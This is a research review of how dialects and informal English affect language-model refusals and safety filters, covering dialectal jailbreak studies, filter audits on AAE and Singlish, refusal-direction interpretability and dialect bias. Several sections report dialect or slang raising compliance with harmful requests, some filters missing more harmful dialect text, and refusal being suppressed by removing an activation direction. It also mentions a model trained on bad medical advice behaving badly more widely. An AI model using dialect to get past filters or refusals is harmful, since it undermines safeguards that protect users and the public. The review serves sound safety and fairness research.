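Dialect raised compliance by 5 points on average. Of the eight changes, only the rises for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and OpenChat are larger than chance would normally produce. Because the benchmark counts any reply without substantial help as a refusal, a fall in compliance could also mean that the model misunderstood the request.

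Slang is the more interesting comparison because it is the closest these studies come to informal standard English. For the first five models in the table, dialect and slang changed compliance by nearly the same amount, so the apparent effect of dialect in those models may come from informal wording in general. OpenChat and Mistral don't fit this explanation. Dialect raised OpenChat's compliance by 12 points while slang left it unchanged, and slang lowered Mistral's by 11 points while dialect left it unchanged.

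*What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (2026) found that harmful requests merely translated into a Chinese dialect succeeded at most 8% of the time against GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

### AAE and newer models

There appears to be no sizeable published test of harmful requests in AAE, only a small experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. This is a serious gap, because AAE is one of the two dialects for which Haq and Saldías claimed a jailbreak. Results for Pidgin or Singlish can't substitute for tests in AAE. AAE is much closer to standard English than Pidgin is, so models should understand it more easily, but they may also recognize harmful requests more easily.

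Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran the *SORRY-Bench* rewordings on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They report a single average for six writing styles, including dialect and slang. This average was higher than the result for plain requests by 2.3 points for GPT-5.5 (17.0% to 19.3%), 1.7 points for Sonnet 5 (18.2% to 19.9%) and 0.4 points for Opus 4.8 (23.2% to 23.6%).

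An average over six styles could hide a larger effect of dialect, but the same results limit how large that effect could be for GPT-5.5. Slang drew the most compliance from that model of all 20 rewordings, at 26.1%, so dialect can have raised compliance by at most about 9 points, compared with 14 for GPT-4o in the original benchmark. The limit is approximate because Latif and colleagues warn that the plain and reworded requests may not have been tested with identical settings. For the Claude models, persuasion drew the most compliance, at 58% and 59%, which is too high to put a useful limit on the effect of dialect.

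Even these models are no longer the strongest available. No one appears to have published a test of harmful requests in dialect on OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4.

### Differences by model, variety and type of harm

Writing harmful requests in dialect makes some models more likely to comply, but not all. Pidgin significantly increased harmful answers from Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B but did not change the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that rarely gives harmful answers in English may still give them often in another variety. For example, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 wrote hateful tweets in at most 2% of cases in English but in about a third of cases in Singlish.

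The evidence is too thin to rank varieties by how much they weaken safety. Only two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, appear in both the Pidgin and the Singlish studies. In Pidgin, harmful answers rose by 5 points for GPT-4o mini, which could be chance, and by 12 points for Llama. In Singlish, hateful tweets rose by 31 and 21 points, respectively. But the Singlish task covered only hateful content and kept the instruction in English, so the differences between the studies may be due to the task as much as the variety.

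The type of harm makes a clearer difference. The table combines results from all six models in the Pidgin study, with 180 replies for each type of harm in each language.

| Type of harm | Refusal, English | Refusal, Pidgin | Attack success, English | Attack success, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural stereotypes | 18 | 9 | 26 | 44 |
| Hate and abuse | 33 | 27 | 22 | 27 |
| Political manipulation | 40 | 32 | 29 | 27 |
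| Harmful instructions | 52 | 52 | 27 | 27 |

Stereotype requests account for nearly all of the overall rise in harmful answers. Their rate of harmful answers rose from 26% to 44%, a highly significant increase, while the changes for the other three types could be due to chance. Anyanwu and colleagues suggest that socially framed harm is harder for models to recognize than an explicit request for something dangerous. This fits the English results, where the models also refused stereotype requests least often. The annotators counted overly positive generalizations about a group as harmful, so some of the harmful answers to stereotype requests were probably fairly mild.

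Pidgin changed neither the refusal rate nor the attack success rate for harmful instructions, which include guidance on dangerous or illegal acts. People who worry about jailbreaks usually have this type of request in mind. With 180 replies per language, the test cannot rule out a rise or fall of about 9 points.

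## Tests of separate safety filters on dialect

A separate safety filter can block a harmful request that the language model would have answered. The Pidgin and Singlish tests measured only what models wrote. Filters need tests of their own, because dialect could make a filter miss harmful text or block harmless text.

### Misses and false alarms

A filter's true positive rate is the share of harmful texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. For example, a filter that flags 70 of 100 harmful SAE prompts and 15 of 100 harmless SAE prompts has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 15%.

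Suppose the filter then screens the same 200 prompts in a dialect. If it flags 60 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, dialect has helped harmful requests get through. If it flags 85 harmful and 30 harmless ones, dialect has made it flag more prompts of both kinds, so it misses half as many harmful prompts as before but blocks twice as many harmless ones. Only the first result would support the claim that dialect evades filters.

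Most filters score each text and flag everything above a threshold, so an operator can trade false positives against false negatives by changing the threshold. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, point out that raising the threshold to spare dialect speakers false positives also gives them less protection from abuse. They tested five open systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if a report gives only false positives.

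In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services missed hate speech in coded language and wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. They also often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. A filter like that might react to the statement "I'm Black" itself, although the study examined hate speech rather than users' introductions.

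### Early findings on AAE

Since 2019, research on AAE and filters has mostly been about false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues review two studies from that year. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in AAE as offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five labeled AAE tweets as abusive substantially more often than SAE tweets.

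Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A classifier trained on the original labels would learn to treat ordinary AAE as a sign of abuse, so it would tend to flag harmless AAE rather than let harmful AAE through.

### An audit of filters for image generators

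Text-to-image systems draw a picture from a written description, and many first screen the description with a safety filter. Kim, Choi and Kim tested such filters in *Not Safe for All* (August 2026), using the same descriptions in SAE and five other varieties of English. They took 2,216 harmful descriptions from an existing benchmark, in categories such as gore, weapons and drug crime, and also used 2,400 harmless descriptions of subjects such as food, animals and trains. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrote each description in AAE, Singlish, Indian English, Jamaican English and Chicano English, a variety influenced by Spanish.

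Kim and colleagues tested three text filters:

- NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier that gives each text a score from 0 to 1 and flags scores above 0.5.
- LatentGuard flags a description if its meaning is close enough to a list of harmful concepts.
- OpenAI's moderation service scores text for several kinds of harm. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it is also the hate-speech filter for ChatGPT.

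The table gives the percentage of harmful and harmless descriptions that each filter flagged.

| Variety | NSFW-T, harmful | NSFW-T, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | OpenAI, harmful | OpenAI, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 71.6 | 15.6 | 37.3 | 3.8 | 30.0 | 0.2 |
| AAE | 88.1 | 32.4 | 52.4 | 8.1 | 26.9 | 0.1 |
| Singlish | 74.1 | 21.3 | 41.9 | 8.6 | 28.5 | 0.3 |
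| Chicano English | 76.1 | 43.8 | 45.2 | 2.8 | 28.2 | 0.2 |
| Indian English | 69.4 | 15.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 | 29.8 | 0.2 |
| Jamaican English | 73.2 | 8.0 | 41.7 | 6.5 | 25.4 | 0.2 |

NSFW-T's false positive rate rose by 16.8 points for African American English (AAE) and 28.2 points for Chicano English. A harmless description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in Standard American English (SAE) and 0.69 in AAE.

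For AAE, NSFW-T's true positive rate rose by almost the same amount, 16.5 points. The filter therefore flagged both harmful and harmless descriptions more often in AAE than in SAE, but separated them about as well. It separated them less well in Chicano English and better in Jamaican English, where it flagged slightly more harmful descriptions and about half as many harmless ones.

LatentGuard flagged harmful descriptions more often in African American English (AAE) than in Standard American English (SAE), by 15.1 percentage points. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, although the filter is meant to flag harmful descriptions. The filter disadvantages AAE speakers on harmless descriptions, where its false positive rate was 8.1% in AAE, roughly double the 3.8% in SAE.

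OpenAI's service was the only filter that missed more harmful content in all five varieties than in SAE. Its detection rate fell by 3.1 percentage points for AAE, 1.5 for Singlish and 4.6 for Jamaican English, but by only 0.2 for Indian English. It missed 1,551 of the 2,216 harmful descriptions in SAE, 1,620 in AAE and 1,584 in Singlish. The other two filters missed more only in Indian English, where detection fell by 2.2 points for NSFW-T and 2.7 for LatentGuard.

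The starting rate of 30% is low partly because OpenAI's service has no categories for more than a third of the harmful descriptions, which were about logos, cartoon characters, political figures or political metaphors. If the service almost never flags these in any variety, the fall in detection for the remaining descriptions would be larger, at nearly 5 points for AAE.

Kim and colleagues also tested OpenAI's service in two other languages. It detected 31.9% of harmful descriptions in Standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic but 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. False positives barely changed in either language. These results make it less likely that the drop in detection for AAE was due to chance, but they still cover only one service.

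### The misspelling control

A filter might react to any unusual text, not just dialect. To test this, Kim and colleagues compared each dialect description with a misspelled SAE version that was equally far from the original.

They measured distance with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The control had four steps:

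1. Measure the similarity between the SAE description and its dialect version. For harmful descriptions in AAE, this averaged 0.81.
2. Replace, delete or swap random letters in the SAE description. Adjust the number of errors until the misspelled version is as similar to the original as the dialect version is.
3. Run the filter on five differently misspelled versions and average the results.
4. Subtract the change caused by misspellings from the change caused by dialect. The remainder is the part that unusual text alone doesn't explain.

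For the NSFW-T filter, Chicano English raised false positives by 28.2 percentage points, while the misspelling control lowered them by 0.1, a difference of 28.3 points. The table gives the same comparison for other filters and varieties, in percentage points.

| Filter and type of description | Variety | Change with dialect | Change with misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless | AAE | +16.8 | 0.0 |
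| NSFW-T, harmful | AAE | +16.5 | −3.8 |
| LatentGuard, harmful | AAE | +15.1 | −3.6 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | AAE | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | Singlish | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| OpenAI, harmful | AAE | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| OpenAI, harmful | Singlish | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| OpenAI, harmful | Jamaican English | −4.6 | −2.8 |

Misspellings reproduced most of LatentGuard's extra false positives for AAE and Singlish, more than a third of the fall in OpenAI's detection for AAE, and about 60% of the fall for Jamaican English. They did not reproduce the large increases in flagging by NSFW-T, or LatentGuard's increase for harmful descriptions. Kim and colleagues describe the effect of misspellings as negligible, which is accurate for NSFW-T's false positives but not for LatentGuard's false positives or OpenAI's detection in these dialects.

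OpenAI's service also did worse on misspelled text in another test. *LionGuard 2* (2025) randomly changed letters, capitals and punctuation in Singlish texts, and the service's F1 score fell from 64.0% to 52.2%. F1 combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful. An unfamiliar spelling can hide a harmful word from a filter, whether the spelling comes from a dialect or a typing error.

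The misspelling control also doesn't test the effect of informality. One SAE description of a train mentions "headlights and interior lights glowing", and the Chicano English version has the lights "all glowing and stuff". The SAE version scored 0.15 and the Chicano English version 0.93, while five misspelled versions scored between 0.05 and 0.16. But speakers of many varieties of English use "and stuff" casually. A casual SAE version would show whether NSFW-T responded to dialect or to informal writing. Slang raised the same problem in the *SORRY-Bench* results.

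Changes that move a text equally far in CLIP's embeddings also don't necessarily move it equally far for the filters, which may represent text differently. Kim and colleagues checked the direction of the changes as well as their size, and found that dialect moved the embeddings in a slightly different direction from misspellings. For harmful AAE descriptions, the directions of a dialect change and a misspelling change had an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.44 for two misspelling changes.

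### Indian English and the quality of the translations

Indian English hardly changed the results for NSFW-T or OpenAI's service. Kim and colleagues conclude that filters associate the features of marginalized dialects with toxicity, rather than penalizing unfamiliar grammar in general.

The harmful descriptions are weak evidence for this, because their Indian English versions were nearly identical to the SAE originals and a filter should treat nearly identical texts alike. The Indian English versions had an average similarity to the originals of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for Singlish and 0.81 for AAE. The harmless descriptions are better evidence, because their Indian English and Singlish versions were about equally similar to SAE (0.75 and 0.74), but NSFW-T's false positives rose by only 0.1 points for Indian English and by 5.7 for Singlish.

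GPT-5.4 wrote all the dialect versions, and no native speakers checked them. The AAE description of the unmade bed has "sittin'", "comin'", "da window" and "lil'" in a single prompt, far more than the roughly one listed feature per message that Fleisig and colleagues found in real writing. GPT-5.4 also refused to translate some of the most graphic descriptions. Kim and colleagues kept only descriptions it had translated into all five varieties, so explicit material is underrepresented.

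To check whether the translations had changed the meaning, Kim and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the dialect descriptions back into SAE. They then compared the results with the originals:

- OpenAI's service gave both versions the same verdict in 98.9% of pairs.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave them the same harm rating, on a five-point scale, in 94.9% of pairs.
- A model trained to compare content judged that they had the same content in 98.5% of pairs and different content in 0.07%. Its answers for the rest depended on the order of the texts.

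These checks make it very unlikely that changes in meaning caused NSFW-T's large increases, but the evidence is weaker for OpenAI's small falls in detection. Among the harmful descriptions, OpenAI's verdict changed in 2.2% of pairs, and its detection fell by an average of 2.3 points across the five varieties. If most of the changed verdicts went from harmful to harmless, slightly softer translations could account for much of the fall. Some of the changes probably came from the translation back into SAE, which can introduce its own errors.

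### Safeguards after the text filter

Kim and colleagues also tested the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safeguards. Automated classifiers rated its images about equally harmful whichever variety the description was written in, so any large difference in what users receive would have to come from the safeguards.

Two safeguards that work during image generation differed widely in how often they moved harmless images noticeably away from the request. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the embedding of the description, did this to about 20% of the images in SAE, compared with 44% in AAE and 42% in Singlish. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image while the generator is producing it, did this to about 1% or fewer in every variety.

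PromptGuard's rate also rose to 40% for Indian English, so the near-zero result for that variety doesn't hold for every safeguard. The measure is rough because it counts any large drop in similarity between the image and the SAE description, and a change in style or layout could cause such a drop without any censorship.

### Filters tested on Singlish

Several other studies have tested filters on Singlish without a matched SAE version. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) used Singaporean forum comments that three language models had labelled safe or unsafe. OpenAI's service caught 56% of the unsafe comments, and 26% of the comments it flagged were safe. The test doesn't show whether the service would have done better on the same comments in SAE.

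In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 filters on 1,341 Singlish texts. Among the filters with the clearest results, F1 scores ranged from 37.8% for Google's Perspective API to 81.7% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Most filters treated "jump down MRT track", a Singlish expression of frustration that refers to Singapore's rail network, as a sign of self-harm.

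The F1 scores are a weak measure of false alarms because 76.6% of the texts were unsafe. A filter that flagged every text would have scored about 87%, higher than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The test was also harder because Chua and colleagues generated 22% of the texts by searching for examples that fooled existing filters.

Chua and colleagues compare WildGuard's average of 86.1% on English benchmarks with its average of 47.3% on their own benchmark across Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. WildGuard scored 78.9% on Singlish alone, and its 2.3% score on Tamil accounts for much of the drop. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that Singlish in particular defeats the filter.

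### Stated identity and dialect in hate-speech classification

Developers can also use a general language model as a filter by asking it to classify text. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested how two cues about a speaker affect the model's classification. Their study is the closest parallel to Haq and Saldías's comparison of stated identity with dialect, but they counted changes in classification rather than refusals.

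One test used 3,000 sentences from online forums, 600 hateful and 2,400 not, with two versions of each sentence for each of five identities: African American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean. One version stated the speaker's identity before the original sentence, as in "The Indian person said". For the other, Meta's Llama-3-8B rewrote the sentence in the corresponding dialect without stating the speaker's identity. Four models then classified every version as hateful or not hateful.

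The result was the flip rate, the percentage of sentences for which the model's answer differed from its answer to the original.

| Model | "African American" stated | AAE | "British" stated | British dialect | "Singaporean" stated | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.7 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 20.6 | 9.5 | 23.0 |
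| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

In three of the four models, dialect changed more answers than stated identity did. Averaged over all five identities, GPT-4 Turbo's flip rate was 2.0% for stated identity and 9.6% for dialect. Llama-3-8B was the exception, with 18.1% for stated identity and 13.7% for dialect. The larger Llama model and the newer GPT model were more consistent with both cues. The published version of the paper, by Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), tested a somewhat different set of models but reached the same conclusions about dialect and model size.

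This is the reverse of the pattern in Gemma's refusals, where stated identity had a much larger effect than dialect. But in this experiment, stating an identity only added a few words before the original sentence, while the dialect version replaced the sentence. In one example, a British version turned a threat to shoot children into a wish to give them a "bashing". When an answer changes after such a rewrite, the new content may be the cause, rather than the dialect.

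The British results suggest that rewriting had a large effect. British English isn't marginalized in the way AAE is, yet British rewrites changed more answers than AAE ones in three of the four models. Llama-3-8B also wrote a refusal message in place of 372 of the 15,000 dialect versions. If those messages stayed in the test, models would probably have classified them as not hateful. That could account for up to 2.5 points of the average flip rate for dialect, about a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's total.

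The stated identities are easier to compare with each other because the rest of the text stayed the same. Llama-3-8B changed its answer for 24.0% of sentences attributed to an African American speaker and 12.7% of those attributed to a British one, so the label affected it. For GPT-4 Turbo, the difference was half a percentage point. Like Haq and Saldías's study, this one had no neutral introduction, such as "The person said", for comparison.

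Flip rates also combine misses with false alarms, so they don't show how common each error was. GPT-4 Turbo's classification flipped for 8.5% of the AAE sentences, or about 256. If all of these were hateful, the model stopped recognizing about 43% of the hateful sentences, and if all were harmless, it wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless ones. Malik and colleagues report that hateful sentences became "not hateful" in most models, but also that harmless sentences in AAE or Jamaican English were more likely than those in other dialects to become "hateful".

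### Whether dialect evades filters

Dialect can help text evade one safety filter and make another more likely to flag it. OpenAI's service flagged harmful AAE descriptions less often than their SAE versions, but NSFW-T and LatentGuard were much more likely to flag the same AAE descriptions. The effect also depends on the variety, since NSFW-T flagged far more harmless descriptions in Chicano English and fewer in Jamaican English.

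OpenAI's service missed slightly more harmful descriptions in AAE, Singlish and several other varieties than in SAE, although unusual spelling or changes in translation may explain part of the difference. Dialect would still have been an unreliable way to get past the service, which flagged about nine-tenths as many harmful descriptions in AAE as in SAE.

None of these experiments tested a filter and a chatbot together. A service that uses both gives a harmful answer to a dialect request only if the filter passes the request and the model complies. If the model complies more often in dialect but the filter also flags dialect more often, the service might give fewer harmful answers while blocking more harmless requests.

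## Proposed mechanisms and the evidence for each

At least five mechanisms could explain why a stated identity or a dialect changes how often a model refuses. Haq and Saldías use two without distinguishing them. They argue that words such as "Black" trigger refusals and that dialect prompts lack those words, but they also describe dialect as "a signal for the model to lower its guard". These claims differ because a missing trigger leaves the model's other defenses intact.

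| Explanation | How it would work | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Word trigger | The model has learned to refuse when certain words for groups appear. | Names of groups have no effect elsewhere in the prompt. |
| Poor transfer | Safety training in standard English has less effect on other varieties. | Refusals don't fall when dialect replaces standard English. |
| Inferred identity | The model guesses who the user is and treats that person differently. | AAE and "I'm Black" change refusals in opposite directions. |
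| Conversational cue | A biography makes the model expect a personal task and ask for details. | A biography that doesn't mention race has no effect. |
| Poor comprehension | The model misreads dialect, so it doesn't notice a reason to refuse. | The model carries out dialect instructions as well as standard ones. |

More than one of these could be true of the same model.

### Words that trigger refusals

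Hateful requests often name a group, so safety training could teach a model to associate the name itself with refusing. The word "Black" would then make a refusal more likely even in a harmless self-introduction.

Some evidence fits this explanation well. Gemma refused more often when one word of the biography changed from "White" to "Black", and some models refused far more often as a "black person" than as an "african-american person".

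GPT-5.2's refusals, which occurred in English but never in Swahili, also seem to be a reaction to English words. But a model might convert Swahili into English concepts internally, and those could still trigger a refusal. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* looked for signs of this in Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, using 27 pairs of prompts. It used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state at each of 37 layers into a prediction of the next word. While the model read Swahili, the English word for the group was never a likely prediction. Its best rank averaged worse than 40,000th out of about 150,000 possible tokens.

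The same probe measured how far the predictions for the English and Swahili prompts diverged, on a scale where 0 means identical. The divergence grew from about 0.035 in the early layers to between 0.15 and 0.24 in the late ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model represents social groups separately in each language. However, the two prompts have continuations in different languages, so their predictions would diverge even if the underlying concept were the same. The probe also didn't measure refusals, and Qwen-2.5-3B is far smaller than GPT-5.2.

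Haq and Saldías's results count against the idea that a group's name alone triggers refusals. The openings about religion name a belief system, such as Islam, in all six conditions, but Gemma refused them more often than openings about gender only when the prompt included a biography. Without a biography, it refused them slightly less often. To fit these results, a word trigger would have to be limited to words that users apply to themselves.

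It would also have to include "White", unless something else in the White biography caused its higher refusal rate.

### Safety training that does not carry over

Most safety training and testing is in English, mainly standard English. A model might therefore learn to refuse requests that resemble its training examples in style as well as content. A harmful request in dialect resembles them less in style, so the model might answer it even if it understands it perfectly.

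Testing a prompt that states "I'm Black" and is also written in AAE could help distinguish this explanation from the word trigger, but Haq and Saldías did not test one. If only the trigger words matter, Gemma's refusal rate would stay near 29%. If AAE weakens refusals in general, it would cancel the trigger's effect and the rate would fall toward 5%.

The existing results favor the word-trigger explanation for AAE. A general weakening strong enough to cut refusals from 29% to 5% should also have lowered the plain control's 4.5% refusal rate, but the rate in AAE was 5.4%.

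Singlish lowered the control's refusal rate to 0.8%, roughly a sixfold drop in the odds of refusal. If it had the same effect on prompts with the Singaporean biography, refusals would fall from 18.8% to about 4%. If a word alone triggered the refusals, they would stay near 19%.

Evidence from other languages doesn't suggest that refusals weaken uniformly outside English. Martorell and colleagues translated their requests about power, along with control requests that shift nobody's power, into seven other languages, including Hindi and Swahili. For each type of request, the average refusal rates in the eight languages were within 5 percentage points of each other. English tied with Hindi for the highest rate on the control requests, but had the second-lowest rate on requests to gain power without taking it from anyone. Individual models refused noticeably more in some languages than in others,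 but those languages were largely different for each model.

### Dialect in the training data

Poor transfer would be more likely if models had seen little AAE. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examines AAE in the large text collections that models learn from before safety training. According to Haq and Saldías's summary, AAE makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections, and automatic quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately.

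By document count, AAE can be about as rare as Swahili, which makes up about 0.01% of Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages. But AAE shares most of its vocabulary and much of its grammar with SAE, so a model can apply much of what it has learned from SAE to AAE. Scarcity also doesn't predict whether refusals will rise or fall, because a model unfamiliar with a dialect could overlook harmful requests in it or treat harmless ones as suspicious.

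Training a model on preferences can add further bias. Developers often do this with a reward model, which scores replies in place of a human rater. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on paired texts in AAE and White Mainstream English, another name for SAE. The AAE texts included machine translations and human writing. On average, the reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately for AAE, and they frequently scored AAE texts lower than their SAE counterparts.

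A model trained on less accurate scores could learn less reliably how to handle AAE requests, and lower scores for AAE replies would make it less likely to write in AAE. Neither effect is a reason to expect fewer refusals specifically, and a 4% drop in accuracy is small compared with the near disappearance of refusals claimed for dialect jailbreaks.

### Refusal as a direction inside the model

Researchers can also look for the cause inside a model. Each layer represents every token in the prompt as a list of numbers, called activations. These numbers work like coordinates, so each prompt has a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

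In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that one direction in this space controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. They calculated it from average activations:

refusal direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

Removing the refusal direction from the activations made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful instructions. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions too. As a simplified example, suppose activations had only two coordinates and the refusal direction ran along the first. Removing it would change (3, 4) to (0, 4), and adding it would increase the 3.

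*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) tested whether this direction is the same in other languages. According to Ivanova's summary in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), a direction calculated from English worked almost perfectly in the other languages, as did directions calculated from other languages in which the model reliably refuses. But the activations often separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in languages other than English.

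Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with languages that have less training data. In the table, separation measures how clearly the activations for harmful and harmless prompts form two groups. A value near 1 means the groups are distinct, and a value near 0 means they overlap.

| Language | Harmful requests not refused (%) | After adding the English direction (%) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
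| English | 4.9 | not reported | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | not reported | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |

The English direction restored nearly all refusals in Belarusian but only about half in Tajik and Bashkir. Directions calculated from Tajik and Bashkir had little or no useful effect even in those languages. Ivanova counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so some of the apparent failures may be confused replies.

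AAE and Singlish are much closer to standard English than Belarusian is, so the English refusal direction would probably work on them too. Dialect could still reduce refusals if it shifted harmful prompts less along that direction.

### Recognizing harm and acting on it

When a model answers a harmful request, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or recognized it and still not refused. Two recent studies of languages with little training data point to different explanations.

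Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English shift from harmless to harmful prompts also appears in each language:

retained share = (*e* · *t*) / (*e* · *e*) × 100%

Here *e* is the English refusal direction and *t* is the corresponding shift in the other language. The dot multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. A share of 100% means harmful prompts move as far along the English direction as they do in English, and a negative share means they move the opposite way.

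For literal translations, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 tabulated combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Llama with Swahili, at 27%. Averaged over the prompts, the models gave standard refusal phrases a probability of only about 1%.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent harmful concepts in these languages, but that these representations aren't connected to refusal. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they split some text, especially Amharic, into many small fragments, which probably distorted the measurements.

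In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the languages with the most training data but only 43.9% in those with the least. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low, at 9.8% in the languages with the least data.

Aziz and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction from ten languages with plenty of data and scored every prompt by its position along that direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But harmful prompts in the languages with the least data had lower scores overall, so fewer of them reached the range in which models refuse.

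Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 10. If harmful prompts average 12 in English and 8 in Swahili, while harmless ones average 4 and 2, the scores still separate harmful from harmless prompts in Swahili, but the model would answer most of the harmful Swahili prompts. When Aziz and colleagues added the harmfulness direction, refusals often recovered, but languages with less data needed a larger addition.

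These findings conflict in part. A small retained share is compatible with good separation if scores vary little within a language, but a negative share is not, because it means that harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average. The conflict could arise because the two studies used different prompts or because Oppong and colleagues calculated their direction from English alone.

Other research supports the distinction between recognizing harm and refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak suppresses its refusal.

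None of these activation studies included AAE or Singlish. Researchers could extend them by comparing harmfulness scores for matched requests in SAE and dialect. Lower scores for dialect would support the poor-transfer explanation for harmful requests, but would explain little about Gemma's refusals, since Haq and Saldías's prompts were harmless.

### Small experiments with AAE

Informal experiments from December 2025 tested AAE directly, using Qwen2.5-14B. The experimenter wrote a handful of prompts in SAE, such as a question about making money quickly, and had GPT-5.1 rewrite them in AAE. Qwen answered each prompt ten times, and GPT-4o rated the answers for alignment, meaning how well they reflected good values and intentions. The ratings were nearly identical for the two dialects.

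The result doesn't support either poor transfer or inferred identity as a mechanism in this model. But the test used too few prompts to rule out a small effect, and it measured alignment ratings rather than refusal rates.

The experimenter also tested a version of the model that other researchers had trained to give bad medical advice in SAE. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. On most of the prompts, the model's answers were rated better in AAE than in SAE, with at least two exceptions. The bad behavior learned in SAE may have carried over only partly to AAE. This is weak evidence that good behavior learned in SAE could also transfer poorly to AAE.

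In a third experiment, the experimenter trained the model on about 7,000 examples, half of them AAE requests with bad answers and half SAE requests with good ones. The model's AAE answers then received clearly lower ratings than its SAE answers on every test prompt, though some of its SAE answers were also bad. A model can evidently detect AAE and respond differently to it. But the experimenter created this link deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary safety training also creates it.

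### Guessing who the user is

A model may infer a user's race from dialect and then rely on stereotypes about that group or treat it with special caution. If so, writing in AAE should change refusals in the same direction as stating "I'm Black", though perhaps by less.

The best-known evidence that models judge people by dialect comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched-guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers' character from recordings in different dialects or languages. Instead of recordings, they gave language models written text in AAE or SAE. A typical prompt was "A person who says [text] is", and they compared how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives.

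Some of the AAE and SAE texts had the same meaning, while others differed in topic, as real writing often does. The models associated AAE with more negative traits, such as "dirty" and "lazy", but gave comparatively positive descriptions when prompts mentioned African Americans openly. This gap between covert and overt judgments was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained with human feedback. The covert bias also affected predictions about people's employability and criminality, and neither increasing model size nor training with human feedback solved the problem.

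Haq and Saldías see a parallel between their results and those of Hofmann and colleagues, since in both studies a model reacts differently to a named race than to a dialect. But naming the race led to more favorable descriptions in Hofmann and colleagues' study and to more refusals from Gemma in Haq and Saldías's. Both could be forms of caution about race, though neither study tested that.

The covert bias also appears in somewhat newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini on 2,019 pairs of AAE and SAE tweets with the same intent. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They rated the AAE tweets lower for intelligence, politeness and articulation and higher for aggression. The bias grew when the two versions were presented together.

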